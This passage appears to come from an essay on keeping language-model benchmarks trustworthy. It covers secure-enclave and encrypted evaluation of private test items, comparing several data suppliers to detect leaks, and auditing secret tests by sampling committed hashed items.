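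Questions that are easier to produce can be replaced more often. LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, publishes new questions every month, drawn from sources more recent than the models' training data, according to *EnigmaForge* (2026). *EnigmaForge* uses a program to generate puzzles. *MedPhysBench* also generates its test items, from a secret 32-byte key, and if the items leak, a new key produces a new set. But generating questions this way works only for tasks where a program can produce both the question and a reliable answer. A developer who has the program can also generate unlimited practice questions.

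Releasing the items lets others spot wrong answers and strange selections, but not a leak to a favoured competitor, because the released file looks the same whether or not somebody saw it early.

### Hiding the questions from the developer

Even an honest supplier can expose its private text by testing a commercial model on the developer's servers. *M-GATE* (2026), a private multilingual benchmark, uses terms that forbid providers to keep its questions or train on them, but some providers don't offer such terms. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers also can't check whether a provider follows them. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, including for requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, then removed 125 connections from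 its zero-retention list.

One way around this, described in *TRUCE* (2024), is to give both the model and the questions to a third party. Both sides then have to trust that party with everything. Sealed hardware, usually called a secure enclave, is meant to reduce the need for trust. The chip encrypts memory so that the machine's owner can't read it, and signs a certificate identifying the software running inside.

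Google DeepMind announced a trial of this method in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

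Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which one party rents the sealed machine. Renting it gives that party no special power except to switch the machine off. Each side checks the signed certificate against the software it expects. They then upload the encrypted model and prompts, along with the code to run them. Nothing runs until each side has reviewed and approved the other's code. A company can black out secret parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The machine then runs the test and releases the results to the agreed recipients.

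Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, but they cite a 2023 article by Nvidia, the chip's maker, rather than a measurement from the trial. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

AVERI still had to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker wouldn't conspire against it, because the security of an enclave depends on that assumption. In this trial, Google owned the model, provided the cloud machine and ran the service that signed and verified the certificate. AVERI also accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders couldn't rebuild an exact copy of the operating system to confirm that it matched the certificate. The arrangement is still better than sending prompts through an ordinary interface, where the server can log them, because Google would have had to subvert its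 own system to read the prompts.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024 that involved Anthropic and the UK's AISI but used only public material. Trask and colleagues report that the trial ran GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured the costs of a different design. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, in enclaves that Amazon rents out:

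| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, and about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper's other headline figure, 21.7 times, compares the cost of the cores without an enclave to that of the graphics processor. Most of the 48-fold difference arises because these enclaves lack a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected it to fall to perhaps fivefold on hardware like that in the later Google trial. They also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so a sealed test can understate what the real product can do.

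Sealed hardware doesn't make a whole service secure. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) discusses a researcher who in 2026 planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter disconnected three providers as a result, and one of them was apparently Phala, which uses only sealed hardware. This doesn't prove that the chips failed, since a prompt can also leak from software that handles it outside the sealed machine.

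Encrypted computation removes the need to trust the chip. The tester encrypts the question, the company runs its model on the encrypted text, and only the tester can decrypt the answer. But the computation is slow. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports that the system Belfort released in November 2026 runs Llama 3.1 8B at two tokens per second. At that speed, a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take nearly three days, compared with about 40 minutes on the graphics processor in the table.

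Encryption alone also doesn't show the tester which model the company ran. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could show this. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how to use them to compare two models on a benchmark when only its hash is public. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

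All these methods protect the questions from the developer being tested, but none prevents the supplier from sending them to that developer's rival.

### Comparing several suppliers

Testing each system with many corrupters and suppliers, as Smith recommended, can also reveal a dishonest supplier. Suppose Claude and Chloe each face 1,000 rounds from four suppliers, with the same corrupter throughout:

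| Supplier | Claude | Chloe | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.93 | 0.75 | +0.18 |
| Jennifer | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.06 |
| Third supplier | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| Fourth supplier | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| Mean | 0.755 | 0.750 | +0.005 |
| Median | 0.715 | 0.755 | −0.040 |

Chloe wins with three of the four suppliers, but John's data put Claude ahead on the mean across all four. Chloe leads on the median, which is much less sensitive to one unusual supplier. Each lead has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance can't explain John's result. If Claude's skill on John's sentences is 0.70, a leak of about 77% of John's list would produce Claude's score of 0.93.

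There could also be an innocent explanation. Perhaps John uses travel diaries and Claude happens to be good at them. The organisers can check by asking another supplier to collect travel diaries. If Claude drops back to about 0.70 on those, the organisers have good reason to suspect a leak.

This test would miss a small leak. If John shared a tenth of his list, Claude would score 0.73 on his data, the same as on the fourth supplier's. Using several suppliers is therefore a more reliable way to limit the damage from cheating than to detect it. First Proof is partly protected in this way within a single test, because the contributing mathematicians hold the solutions. If each contributes one problem, a leak by one of them affects only a tenth of the score.

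*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) calls for replacing single suppliers with a network of validators. These validators would have to be independent in practice, since suppliers that depend on the same client or take their text from the same archive could all favour the same competitor.

### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Private tests have a drawback even when the supplier is honest. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) criticizes them for giving up the openness that lets others audit and reuse the results in order to keep questions secret. *M-GATE* concedes that independent researchers can't rerun its test to reproduce a score.

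FrontierMath, a math benchmark, had an estimated error rate of 5%, which Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to that of ImageNet, a widely used image dataset. But Epoch AI later corrected or removed 42% of the problems. About a third of all the problems had been flagged for fatal errors. If those errors made the official answers wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67%.

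Outsiders could examine only the handful of problems Epoch had made public. Publishing all of them would probably have exposed the errors sooner, because any team whose model lost a point could have checked the answer, but it would also have let every developer train on the answers. Access alone was also not enough, since the mathematicians who did the second review in 2024 could read the problems they sampled and either missed most of the errors or happened to get a much cleaner part of the set.

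*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that suppliers should keep the current questions secret but publish their procedures and submit to independent oversight. Suppliers can also publish some questions. *M-GATE* publishes 10 to 20 grammar items per language and some translation items, but none of these were ever part of the live test. They show readers what the questions look like but don't let them check the live questions for mistakes.

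Checking a random sample of live items, which the supplier then retires, is more informative. If 5% of the items are faulty, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item. The supplier must not choose the sample, since it could pick items it knows to be sound. Commitments can help here too. The supplier hashes each item with its own salt and publishes all the hashes before the test. Afterwards, somebody else picks 60 items at random, and the supplier reveals those items and their salts but keeps the rest secret.

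Outside auditors can check the remaining items under a confidentiality agreement. They should hash the file they receive and compare the results with the published hashes, because otherwise a supplier could show them a carefully checked list and test with another. Each auditor could leak the questions, so there should be few of them, and none should work for a competitor.

Such audits are more necessary in sealed testing because the developer sees only a score. In an ordinary test, a developer that receives the questions can at least notice and dispute a wrong answer in the key.

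Smith proposed releasing a few simple suppliers, corrupters and distinguishers through a public interface where people could inspect all the data, algorithms and scores. Doing this during a test would expose the supplier's private source. If the test is cheap, organisers can combine openness with privacy by publishing everything after they score a round and then collecting new text. For tests like FrontierMath, whose problems are too expensive to discard after each use, a random sample and a thorough outside audit are the better option.
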